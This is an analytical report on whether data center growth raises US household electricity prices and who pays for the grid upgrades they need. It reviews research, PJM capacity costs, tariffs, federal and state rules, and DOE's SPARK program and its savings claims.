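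In a regression that accounts for other influences on prices, 10 percent more demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. In North Dakota, the most striking case, demand grew by almost 40 percent, largely because of data centers, while the price fell by around 3 cents after inflation. California's demand shrank slightly and its price rose by more than 6 cents.

This is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, because businesses that use a lot of electricity have good reason to avoid expensive states and expand in cheap ones. The result also comes from a period, 2019 to 2024, when demand growth was modest in most places and many utilities had spare capacity after years of flat sales.

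*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, found an exception to Berkeley Lab's pattern in PJM's region. Brattle has since helped update Berkeley Lab's study, and the main findings remain largely the same, according to Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026).

### Studies of data centers themselves

Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. They needed something that influences where developers build data centers but has no other connection with electricity prices, so they used the length of highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstate highways, so states with more planned highway tend to have more data centers. They also accounted for each state's population and economic output, which highways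 could have affected too.

The paper found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, although its formula implies a decrease of about 2.4 percent. The statistical range for the reported decrease is 1.4 to 12.1 percent. For 2019 to 2024, the effect was about half as large.

The size of this effect is in doubt. A direct comparison of states in the same region, without the highway data, found an effect close to zero. So did a test of how prices responded from one year to the next, although Watten and colleagues suggest that savings may take time to appear. The highway method can't fully account for lasting differences between states. A state with many miles of highway for its population is likely to be large and rural, and may have cheap power for other reasons, such as nearby coal, gas or wind. The data also leave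 out households that buy power from a separate supplier, as many do in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

The safer conclusion is that data centers did not noticeably raise the average state's residential price through 2024. Watten and colleagues caution that shortages of equipment and power plants could reverse the effect.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied individual utilities and reached a different result. It linked the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 with those utilities' prices and investments, and found that arrival raised residential rates by 2.1 percent and average rates by 2.7 percent. At for-profit utilities, average rates rose by 5.6 percent. The increases were larger in states with competitive electricity markets and smaller where utilities made fuller use of their equipment.

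Both studies could be right. Prices could rise for customers of a utility that has to build new substations and lines, while the state's average price stays flat or falls because other utilities have spare capacity. Meeks and colleagues' findings narrow the Berkeley Lab result. Growth in demand can still lower prices, but only if the utility can serve it without a lot of new investment.

Another 2026 paper, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, estimated that the first data center in a county raised residential rates by 3.6 percent in areas where the utility served few other counties. E3 considers this finding early evidence because the full sample gave no clear result and the typical facility was only 10 MW, a hundredth the size of some campuses developers now propose.

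University of Southern California researchers found that congestion added $2.30 per MWh to the local wholesale price in the year after the first data center opened at a point on the grid, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That is less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and most households pay a price averaged over a much larger area. But SPARK's upgrades could reduce this kind of cost.

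The most detailed estimates for wholesale markets come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated which power plants would have run in each hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers. They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide. By late 2025, the increase was roughly $0.50 to $2 per MWh, or at most 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

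The simulation leaves out the capacity market and the cost of wires, so it misses the largest known increase, in PJM, and any savings from spreading fixed costs. It also assumes companies would have built the same power plants without data centers. If expected demand led them to build more, the true effect on prices was smaller.

### Other reasons bills are rising

Data centers can't explain most of the price increase in places like California. Watten and colleagues attribute much of that state's increase to utilities' heavy spending on preventing wildfires and paying for the damage. Kay and colleagues found that data centers added less than 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to wholesale prices in most of California, even under their highest assumptions.

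Utilities across the country are also replacing old poles, wires and transformers, often at higher prices than before the pandemic, and repairing storm damage. This work has little to do with data centers, which usually connect at high voltage and make little use of the local network. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* reports that for-profit utilities asked regulators for $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. Part of that money would pay for serving data centers, but the total doesn't show how much.

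Natural gas had a large effect on wholesale electricity prices in 2025. Gas plants produce about 40 percent of US electricity and often set the wholesale price. The average spot price of gas rose 56 percent that year, after an inflation-adjusted record low in 2024, according to EIA data reported by Utility Dive. An efficient gas plant burns about seven million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, so the increase of about $1.20 per million Btu raised its fuel cost by more than $8 per MWh. That is at least four times the nationwide effect of data centers on wholesale prices in Kay and colleagues' simulation.

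Data centers probably had little effect on the price of gas itself. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centers accounted for only about 2 percent of US gas consumption in 2024, including the gas that power plants burned to supply them.

The latest increase is harder to attribute to gas. Power plants paid 9 percent less for gas in the second and third quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, according to EIA, yet residential electricity prices kept rising. This is partly because changes in fuel costs take time to reach bills, but the growing cost of wires and capacity probably explains more of the increase.

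Plant closures reduce supply as demand grows. EIA expects 13 GW of coal plants to close by the end of 2027. The Trump administration has kept some coal plants open past their planned closing dates, but Levy and Daly describe these plants as expensive to run, so keeping them open can also raise bills. Developers were due to add 72 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind power in 2026 and 2027. These additions lower fuel costs but do less to meet demand on winter evenings.

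Wiser and colleagues found that state policies had also raised prices. These included requirements to buy renewable power in some states and generous payments for rooftop solar, especially in California. Solar households buy less electricity from the utility but still rely on its wires, so other customers have to cover more of the fixed cost. A new data center that uses spare capacity has the opposite effect, leaving other customers with less of the fixed cost to cover.

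### Why the answer differs by region

The table converts the main estimates into monthly amounts for a household using 860 kilowatt-hours. The estimates cover different costs and periods, so they can't be added together.

| Estimate | Where and when | Approximate monthly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, doubling of capacity | US states, 2015–24 | $5 lower |
| Meeks and colleagues, arrival of a data center | US utilities, 2010–24 | $3 higher |
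| Kay and colleagues, wholesale energy only | Virginia and the Carolinas, 2024–25 | $4 higher |
| Kay and colleagues, wholesale energy only | Pacific Northwest, 2024–25 | $3 higher |
| Kay and colleagues, wholesale energy only | Texas, 2024–25 | Less than $1 higher |
| Monitoring Analytics, capacity only | PJM, 2028–29 | $7 higher |

Conditions are least favorable in PJM, where demand is growing fast, few new plants are opening, and many households depend on suppliers that pay market prices for both energy and capacity. The large costs began only in June 2025, when the first of the expensive capacity years started, so a study that ends in 2024 doesn't cover them.

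In Virginia, the answer depends on the years examined. The state has more data centers than any other, yet its residential electricity prices rose by about the national average through 2024. Its largest utility, Dominion, belongs to PJM but owns many power plants, and their market earnings offset part of what its customers pay. By August 2025, however, Virginia's residential prices were rising about twice as fast as the national average.

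Texas also has many data centers, but until recently it had enough new supply to keep up. Kay and colleagues attribute the small effect there to Texas building new plants faster than anywhere else in the country. Texas has no capacity market, so a demand forecast doesn't directly add billions of dollars to current bills. But if supply runs short, wholesale energy prices can jump to thousands of dollars per MWh, and retail companies eventually pass the cost on to customers.

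In most of the Southeast, regulated utilities own their plants, so when rising demand brings more expensive plants into use, customers don't pay the higher cost for all their power, as customers in PJM do. But they could end up paying for new plants that turn out not to be needed. The Department of Energy says its $26.5 billion in loans to utilities in Georgia and Alabama will help add more than 16 GW of power and save customers $7 billion. The saving presumably comes from cheaper borrowing. Whether customers save money overall will depend more on the expected data centers arriving and paying enough to cover the new plants.

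In the Pacific Northwest, Kay and colleagues found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by about $4 per MWh, nearly as much as in Virginia and the Carolinas. Utilities there, as in the Southeast, own many of their plants, so households may see less of this increase than the table suggests. But in California, which has the highest prices in the mainland US, data centers had almost no effect.

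### What the forecasts show

Nearly all the models predict larger increases than customers have seen so far. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers could raise wholesale prices by about 20 percent by 2028 if companies build a moderate share of what they have planned. If companies build everything and run it constantly, the increase would be about 50 percent, though the researchers consider that highly improbable. Developers often propose the same project in several places, and few data centers run at full power all the time.

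*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2026) models 371 announced data center projects in Texas that would need 38.9 GW by 2030. It finds that serving all of them would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs from May to October, or about $14 a month for a household using 860 kilowatt-hours. Texans use more than that in summer, so many would pay more. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission.

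Building only a quarter of the projects would still produce about 60 percent of the wholesale increase. Households could therefore face noticeably higher costs even if most of the announced data centers never open.

Zhou and colleagues' results also show that transmission is most valuable where it is hard to build power plants close to the new demand. In one version of the model, companies could add gas plants only where such plants already exist. Serving the data centers then cost $16.7 billion a year in new plants and batteries, but $4.5 billion if the grid could expand too. When companies could instead build gas plants next to the data centers, the cost was about $4.3 billion with or without new lines, and the increase for households fell to 0.92 cents.

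Another model of the Texas market, in *AI for AI* (2026), shows why new power plants alone may not keep prices down. If no one builds more plants, the average wholesale price roughly doubles within a decade. If investors build as many as is profitable, the price still rises from $30 per MWh to between $46 and $49 in six years. Each new plant lowers the price that an investor's other plants earn, so the investor stops building before prices return to their old level. Competition from new companies would weaken this effect, and the model leaves out any savings from spreading the cost of wires.

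These forecasts don't contradict the evidence from before 2025, when utilities had spare capacity and could add plants at reasonable cost. Now buyers may wait as long as seven years for a gas turbine, transformers are scarce, and tariffs and federal delays have made solar and wind projects more difficult. If those shortages ease, prices could again fall as demand grows. If they persist, PJM's recent experience is a better guide to future prices than the national average from 2015 to 2024.

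### What officials, companies and advocates say

The Department of Energy presents data centers as compatible with lower bills as long as the country adds enough power. It blames earlier "energy subtraction" policies for straining the grid, and it promotes both SPARK and a March 2026 pledge by seven technology companies to pay for the power supplies and grid upgrades they need. PJM's auctions support the department's concern about supply and also show that prices can rise years before new supply arrives.

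The technology trade group NetChoice goes further, citing Watten and colleagues in its article *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying* as proof that data centers "are lowering your electric bill". The study estimates an average effect across states through 2024, so it doesn't support that claim for any particular household. Watten and colleagues also warn against assuming that the effect will continue.

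Independent researchers mostly say that it depends on the circumstances. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, attributes the price increases of 2025 to various regional factors, not demand growth alone. Robin Millican, a co-author, wrote on LinkedIn that lower prices are "not automatic" and depend on supply and on how regulators divide the costs.

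Consumer advocates in PJM's states want faster action. In November 2026, they and Monitoring Analytics asked PJM to delay its planned December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability.

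## Who pays for the grid that data centers need, and who gets the added capacity?

Utilities in PJM's region usually spread the cost of connecting data centers across all their customers, including households. Regulators have begun to assign more of the cost to data centers, but the main federal changes were still proposals in early December 2026. SPARK's rules don't reserve any of the new transfer capacity for existing customers, and one of its funding areas favors projects that help serve very large new users.

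### Connections, reinforcement and power plants

A new data center can require spending on its own connection, on the wider grid and on power plants. The table shows who normally pays in PJM, where most of the evidence comes from.

| Cost | What it covers | Who pays by default | How it reaches households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Lines and substations linking the data center to the high-voltage grid | All customers in the local utility's area | Transmission charges |
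| Wider reinforcement | Stronger lines elsewhere to carry the extra power | Customers of several utilities, often in several states | Transmission charges |
| New generation | Building power plants and keeping them available | All customers who buy from the market | Supply charges |

Utilities have traditionally charged an unusual customer directly for its own connection. But many new data centers need 100 to 1,000 MW, so utilities connect them to the high-voltage system, where FERC sets the rates. The utility adds the cost of the new lines and substations to its other transmission costs, and state regulators receive a single total to divide among customers, without seeing how much of it was for any one data center. *Connection Costs*, a September 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group, calls this gap between federal and state regulation a loophole.

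Power plants face a stricter rule. In PJM, a new plant pays for the grid upgrades its connection requires, as Johnston, Liu and Yang explain in a study of connection costs. UCS wants FERC to apply the same rule to lines that a utility builds for a single customer.

Every year, PJM updates each area's share of the cost of the largest reinforcement projects, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Virginia's share therefore grows as its data centers open, but customers in other states still pay part of the cost.

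Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, has asked FERC to change this. Its complaint covers more than $22 billion of projects that the office attributes overwhelmingly to expected data center growth (Jacobs, 2026, *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*). At a 12 percent carrying charge, those projects would cost about $2.6 billion in their first full year. If everyone in PJM shared that cost evenly, a household using 860 kilowatt-hours a month would pay nearly $3 a month.

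In PJM, the cost of generation for data centers reaches households mainly through the capacity market, where data centers account for $6.3 billion of the charges for 2028–29. Where a utility owns its plants, the main risk is that customers will have to pay for plants a data center no longer needs. In Louisiana, Entergy is building ten gas plants for a Meta data center, according to Jacobs. If a plant lasts 30 years but the data center's contract runs for 15, half the plant's original cost is still unpaid when the contract ends. Other customers could have to cover it unless the data center stays or the utility finds another buyer.

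### What connections have cost in PJM

To estimate connection costs, Mike Jacobs of UCS searched the plans that utilities present to PJM. He found 130 projects from 2024 whose only purpose was to connect data centers, costing $4.36 billion in total. Virginia had 60 of them (nearly $2 billion), Ohio had 37 ($1.3 billion), and Pennsylvania had 16 ($492 million). Utilities identified only six of the 130 projects as ones the data center would pay for.

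Jacobs (2025), in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts*, traced how the cost of one of these projects reached customers. A customer in Maryland wanted 300 MW as soon as possible, and the local utility proposed $35.4 million of work to connect it. The utility presented the plan to PJM for information only. The project was then added to PJM's regional plan under a tracking number, and from there its cost went into the transmission rates that all the utility's customers pay.

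Jacobs has since extended the count to eight states. He now puts the total at $4.6 billion for 2024 and $3.1 billion for 2025.

Customers repay these investments over decades. UCS wrote in its 2025 brief that the projects had already cost consumers $5 billion, but utilities had only committed that amount, not collected it. The $4.36 billion would add about $520 million to charges in the first full year. Spread evenly across PJM, that comes to a little under 60 cents on the monthly bill of a household using 860 kilowatt-hours, compared with almost $7 for the capacity costs linked to data centers. Customers in Virginia and Ohio would pay more than average because utilities charge connection costs locally.

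### Do data centers pay their way?

The UCS totals leave out what data centers pay toward the rest of the grid. Suppose a utility's area has a peak demand of 5,000 MW and yearly transmission costs of $500 million, which customers share according to their peak demand. A 300 MW data center then opens, and its connection costs $35.4 million, the same as the one in Maryland.

| | Before | With the connection | With the connection and $300 million of wider upgrades |
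|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly transmission cost | $500 million | $504 million | $540 million |
| Peak demand | 5,000 MW | 5,300 MW | 5,300 MW |
| Cost per kilowatt of peak demand | $100 | $95 | $102 |
| Paid by existing customers | $500 million | $476 million | $510 million |

In the middle case, existing customers help pay for the connection and still save $24 million a year, because the data center takes on part of the cost of the existing grid. They would save another $4 million if the data center also paid for its own connection. UCS is right that the current practice costs other customers money, but that doesn't mean they would be better off without the data center.

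The result changes when the data center also requires major work elsewhere on the grid. At the old rate, it would pay $30 million a year, enough to support about $250 million of new investment. Any investment beyond that amount raises costs for everyone else.

Utilities make similar arguments. Indiana Michigan Power says that "growth should benefit everyone", according to the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), a collection of supportive statements. The energy consultancy E3 has argued that regulation already gives customers considerable protection. In a 2025 study for Amazon, E3 also found that the company's data centers generally paid utilities at least as much as they cost to serve.

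But the savings may not reach households. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, told Pennsylvania's regulator that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest class of customers. UCS says this is standard practice across the country. Where utilities do this, households can help pay for new lines without getting a full share of the revenue.

### Private contracts

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, reviews nearly 50 regulatory cases and focuses partly on another way to shift costs, special contracts, in which a utility and a large customer negotiate their own price. State regulators usually have to approve these contracts, but the terms are often confidential and other customers have little chance to challenge them.

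Suppose serving a data center costs a utility $50 million a year and the data center's contract brings in $42 million. The utility can try to recover the remaining $8 million from its other customers in its next rate case. It has an incentive to offer the discount because winning the data center's business lets it build more and earn a return on the investment.

Martin and Peskoe show that utilities have the means and motive to shift costs this way, but they don't estimate the amount shifted, which would be hard while the contracts are secret. Technology companies say they pay the full cost of their service, and the E3 study for Amazon supports that claim in the cases it covers. Publishing the contracts' prices and the cost of serving each customer would help settle the dispute.

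### AEP Ohio's large-load tariff

Many utilities now have large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very large customers such as data centers. AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, has one of the best-known. In 2023 it stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because it had far more requests than its lines could serve. Ohio's utility commission approved the tariff in July 2025, which allowed the utility to end the pause.

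The tariff applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. That period includes up to four years to gradually increase its use. The owner must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it pays an exit fee if it cancels the project.

Suppose a data center reserves 300 MW at a yearly charge of $100 per kilowatt but uses only 60 MW. Without a minimum charge, it would pay $6 million a year. With a minimum set at 85 percent of its reserved capacity, it would pay for 255 MW, or $25.5 million. The extra $19.5 million covers wires that other customers might otherwise have to pay for.

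After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio said that requests for power had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers had probably asked for power in several places or lacked the money to build. The drop could help households well beyond Ohio, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand even if that demand never appears. But developers may have moved some of the 17 GW of requests to other utilities.

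Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed AEP Ohio's tariff and backed a looser alternative, partly because the tariff singled out data centers. According to Jacobs, Microsoft has also argued in Illinois that it shouldn't have to sign binding commitments to pay the costs it causes.

Jacobs makes the opposite objection, that deposits and minimum payments only ensure that a data center pays its own bill. They don't change how the utility calculates that bill, so other customers still share the cost of the connection. He is right about the calculation but understates what the minimum payment does. In the 5,300 MW example, existing customers save $24 million only if the data center keeps paying for its 300 MW.

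AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so its tariff can't protect customers from higher generation costs. Virginia's regulator has gone further with Dominion, which does own plants. From January 2027, Dominion's new customers of 25 MW or more will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they request and 60 percent of the generation capacity.

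### The technology companies' pledge

Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026: OpenAI, xAI, Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies promised to:

- build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers
- pay for all the power delivery upgrades their data centers require
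- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity
- make backup generators available to grid operators in emergencies
- hire and train local workers

The companies promised to supply generation that is "new or otherwise additive", according to the American Public Power Association. That might include extra output from an existing plant. They also agreed to cover "adequate" network upgrade costs, but the terms don't define "adequate". The terms also don't clearly require a new power plant to open before the data center does. If the data center opens in 2027 and the plant in 2030, other customers could face higher prices for three years.

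The pledge isn't legally binding, although the Department of Energy's data center page says it "requires" companies to do these things. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their data centers won't raise household electricity costs, but they will "voluntarily negotiate" the rates that are supposed to prevent such increases. The proclamation has no penalties, deadlines or means of enforcement. A company's promise becomes enforceable only when the company signs a contract or a regulator puts the terms into a tariff.

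The White House expanded the pledge on 23 July. The new signers included 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers (MeriTalk). Among them were the utilities American Electric Power, Duke Energy and Southern Company (Tom's Hardware, *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*). Utilities' participation matters because they write the tariffs that could put the promises into effect. But the expanded pledge is still voluntary (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*), and energy experts doubted it would do much to protect consumers (Guillén, 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*).

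### Federal rules

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting users of 20 MW or more, including a requirement that they pay for all the network upgrades they need, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones. It suggested defining a large user as a new business customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a high-voltage connection. It also asked for more openness about upgrade costs and for standard cost recovery agreements. Under these agreements, a large customer would promise a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs and provide financial security for it, according to White & Case.

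Such agreements would work much like AEP Ohio's minimum payments. How well they protect households depends on the size of the minimum and which costs the grid operator counts. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reported that advocates from five states said FERC had failed to address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated agreements might not be enough to prevent unfair cost shifts, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

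All six operators responded with proposals between 13 and 19 November. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter article, describes several of the terms:

- MISO would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build the data center.
- The Southwest Power Pool would limit the upgrade costs that the region shares to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less.
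- PJM would study new power plants and large users together in a 12-month process. It would also offer faster service to large users that can cut their demand within five minutes. A customer that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

At $500,000 per MW, a 50 MW customer reaches the Southwest Power Pool's $25 million limit on shared funding, so a 300 MW data center would get no more than a 50 MW one.

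FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions could come in mid-January 2027. Until then, the operators' existing rules apply. The June orders don't cover most of the West and Southeast, which have no regional grid operator.

Federal policy on new generation is also unsettled. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for a special auction to buy new capacity. They wanted to charge the cost to suppliers serving new data centers that had neither arranged their own capacity nor agreed to cut their use when power was short. Under the plan PJM filed in July, PJM would pass remaining costs to the companies that supply customers, and states would decide how to divide those costs between households and data centers, according to Power Magazine. If a state took no action, households could pay part of the cost.

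PJM also wanted to be able to cut power to large users that didn't have matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That month, the Department of Energy urged PJM to track whether data center projects were delayed or canceled, so that PJM could charge the customers responsible for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

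### State laws

States control how utilities divide costs among retail customers, so they can act without waiting for FERC. By July 2026, legislatures or utility commissions in dozens of states had moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including new power plants and lines, according to PBS. The measures vary widely:

- Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts data centers and similar users above 20 MW in their own rate class, with contracts of at least ten years.
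- Maryland passed a law the same year that requires utilities to keep the cost of serving very large customers separate.
- Texas also acted in 2025, requiring new users of at least 75 MW to contribute to the cost of connecting them and to reduce their grid use in emergencies.
- Florida passed a law in May 2026 that Governor Ron DeSantis said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses.
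- New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers.

A separate rate class for data centers protects households only if the utility also separates the data centers' costs. If the cost of connecting a data center stays in the general transmission total, households will keep paying part of it. Maryland's law addresses this problem.

State laws also can't stop costs from crossing state borders. Maryland can decide how its own utilities treat data centers, but it needs FERC's help with the cost of power lines that serve data centers in Virginia.

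In California, the technology industry has opposed legislation to protect consumers from these costs. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the consumer group the Utility Reform Network, called this disappointing because some of the same companies had signed the federal pledge.

### Who gets the capacity that SPARK adds?

The published SPARK criteria do not reserve capacity for households or other existing customers. The Department of Energy said in its slides for applicants that Grid Innovation, the funding area with about 45 percent of the federal money, would give priority to new approaches that can "support the efficient integration of new large loads". The department's goals for the whole program include serving fast-growing areas that may contain data centers.

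The criteria also mention existing customers, requiring Smart Grid projects to offer "measurable affordability benefits to ratepayers", such as lower congestion costs. But a project could meet this requirement when it opens and later lose much of its effect on prices as new data centers use up the extra capacity.

Reserving part of a line for households would be hard. Power from many plants mixes on the grid, and federal rules require transmission owners to offer service on fair terms. A utility generally arranges transmission for all its customers together, based on their expected demand, including demand from data centers. Existing customers keep the service they already have but have no special claim to the spare capacity that could lower their prices.

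SPARK could also reduce what data centers pay to connect, even under a rule that makes them pay for every upgrade they cause. Johnston and colleagues found that earlier spending on the grid lowers connection costs for power plants that come later, and the same could be true for data centers.

Suppose a 300 MW data center would need a $100 million grid upgrade. Under such a rule, its owner would pay the whole cost. But if the utility has already made the upgrade with help from a $50 million SPARK grant, the grid may have enough room and the owner may pay nothing extra. In the 5,300 MW area, the data center would pay only about $360,000 of the upgrade's $6.35 million first-year charge. The companies' pledge might not apply either, because the utility would have finished the work before the data center needed it.

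### PPL's territory

In PPL's part of Pennsylvania, for example, data centers could quickly use up the new capacity. According to Levy and Daly, PPL's forecast of a fivefold increase in peak demand by 2032 depends on data centers still in advanced planning, as well as the two that opened in 2026 and the six under construction.

PPL's peak has been roughly 7.5 GW in recent years, so a fivefold increase would add about 30 GW. That is nearly as much as the 32 GW of growth PJM expected across its whole region from 2024 to 2030, according to FERC. PPL's forecast runs two years longer, but the two forecasts are still hard to reconcile unless PPL attracts a huge share of the region's data centers. Many of the projects in PPL's forecast will probably open late, use less power than planned or never open.

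Even a small part of that growth could use up the capacity SPARK adds. If PPL's Montour line can now carry 1,000 MW and the upgrade meets DOE's target of a 50 percent increase, the extra 500 MW would serve fewer than two data centers as large as those that applied in Maryland. In Ohio, SPARK upgrades could add the equivalent of 5,820 MW, but AES Ohio, the utility for the Dayton area, forecasts more than 6,300 MW of new demand by 2032.

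PPL argues that this growth will help its other customers. In 2025 it told investors that the first gigawatt of data center demand could cut the transmission part of household bills by nearly 10 percent. That is plausible, because adding 1 GW to a 7.5 GW peak would lower each existing customer's share of current costs by about 12 percent, which leaves some room for new investment. But transmission makes up less than $20 of a typical $140 monthly bill, so the saving would be under $2 a month. Each later gigawatt may not save customers as much, because demand of 37 GW would require a much larger grid.

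That saving is smaller than the $7 a month that data centers are expected to add to a PJM household's capacity costs in 2028–29. However, PPL's customers would face most of that increase even if the data centers opened elsewhere in PJM, because the region shares one capacity market. A utility can therefore have good reason to welcome data centers to its own area, even while data centers as a whole raise its customers' bills.

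### Cheaper power for everyone, or faster data centers?

The best argument for sharing the new capacity with data centers is that if they pay full transmission rates for many years, everyone else has to pay less toward the grid. An upgrade can also keep a new data center from raising the local power price, as in the earlier example of a city that draws on distant plants. Most congestion costs occur in a few hundred hours a year, so a data center that cuts its use in those hours leaves room on the line for other customers.

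Critics can point out that data center companies have the most to gain from faster upgrades and could afford to pay for them. Utilities might have made some of these upgrades anyway, or charged the companies for them. In those cases, the grants use taxpayers' money to help some of the world's richest companies open data centers sooner, while other customers pay much of the grant recipients' share of the cost. DOE describes the wider initiative as a way to "win the AI race," which makes this criticism harder to dismiss.

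In PPL's territory, data centers are likely to get most of the new capacity if even a fraction of the planned projects open. Households could still benefit, mainly by avoiding price increases and sharing the cost of the grid with more customers. How much they benefit will depend on whether data centers stay long enough to pay for the lines and whether utilities pass the extra revenue on to households.

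DOE's published criteria don't require SPARK recipients to show how they will charge data centers for the capacity the centers use, but DOE is still negotiating the awards and could ask for this.

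## Could the upgrades lower costs for 100 million people, by how much and when?

The upgrades could lower costs for many people, but probably by too little for most households to notice. A generous estimate is that an average household would save about $17 a year, with little of that likely before 2028. This figure is a rough calculation, because DOE hasn't published its own estimate of the savings.

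### What DOE has claimed

The Department of Energy says the money is "to" lower costs for about 100 million Americans, which is a statement of purpose rather than a forecast. The officials Levy and Daly cite said only that it "could" do so, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that sensor-based line limits were "a quick way to lower electricity prices".

The Department of Energy promised lower costs for households and businesses on 12 March, before it received any applications. On its program page, it repeats the figure of 100 million people without explaining where the number comes from. It doesn't give an amount per household, a baseline for measuring the savings or a start date. Because the claim doesn't specify an amount, it would be true even if each of the 100 million people saved one cent a year, a total of $1 million.

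The Department of Energy probably has better information than it has published, because its call for projects asked applicants to explain how they would deliver measurable savings to ratepayers. It also asked for a cost-benefit analysis, but suggested that this and plans for wider adoption together take up about one page of a 20-page document. Applicants had to document at least one of three benefits: lower congestion and consumer costs, better reliability, or support for growing demand, including cheaper connections for large users. A project could therefore qualify mainly by helping data centers connect.

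### Who are the 100 million people?

The 100 million figure most likely counts people who live in the areas the projects serve. DOE's call for applications lists "number of customers impacted" as an example of an outcome applicants could report, and the department may have added up their answers.

A rough count supports this explanation. The four states whose agencies are receiving grants have about 29 million residents, and TVA's power reaches about 10 million people. PPL and Ameren together have nearly four million customers, or close to 10 million people if each customer represents 2.5 people. These seven of the 31 projects therefore cover about 49 million people, so the full list could easily reach 100 million.

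DOE could instead have counted everyone in the wholesale markets that the projects affect. PJM alone serves about 67 million people. Either method would count people who might benefit, without showing that they will. Either could also count people twice where projects overlap, unless DOE corrected for this.

The number of people served may be a poor measure of the upgrades' effect, as a project in western Pennsylvania shows. FirstEnergy, a utility with customers in several states, plans to test dynamic line ratings and power flow control on an existing line between Butler and Karns City. The research institute EPRI leads the project, which also includes work in Arizona, according to EconoTimes' *FirstEnergy Plans Grid Technology Trial on Pennsylvania Transmission Line* (2026). DOE lists the total cost as $41.7 million, half of it federal money. If DOE counted all of FirstEnergy's Pennsylvania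 customers, a trial on one line would account for millions of the 100 million people.

FirstEnergy hasn't estimated how much capacity the trial will add or how much customers will save. Ameren hasn't estimated customer savings from its much larger project either.

### DOE has given amounts for other programs

In October 2026, DOE made up to $5.13 billion in loans available to Alliant Energy's utilities in Iowa and Wisconsin. DOE forecast savings of more than $1 billion for customers, and Alliant projected up to $1.2 billion over 30 years, according to EconoTimes. Alliant's figure averages $40 million a year, or about $40 for each of its roughly one million electricity customers. The loans are nearly as large as the SPARK program but benefit far fewer people.

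Savings from a loan are also easier to predict. Alliant's $40 million a year is about 0.8 percent of the full loan amount, so the projection is plausible if DOE charges around one percentage point less interest than private lenders would. The difference would need to be somewhat larger as Alliant pays down the debt. Savings from a power line depend on weather, fuel prices and future demand, so DOE would have had to give a range of savings for SPARK, but the applicants' analyses should have provided a starting point.

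### Could 23 gigawatts power 16 million homes?

Dividing 23 GW by 16 million gives about 1.4 kW per home. A household that uses 860 kilowatt-hours a month draws about 1.2 kW on average, so 23 GW could reasonably supply 16 million homes if the power plants ran most of the time. On a hot afternoon, however, a home with air conditioning may draw 3 kW or more. At 3 kW each, 23 GW would supply fewer than eight million homes.

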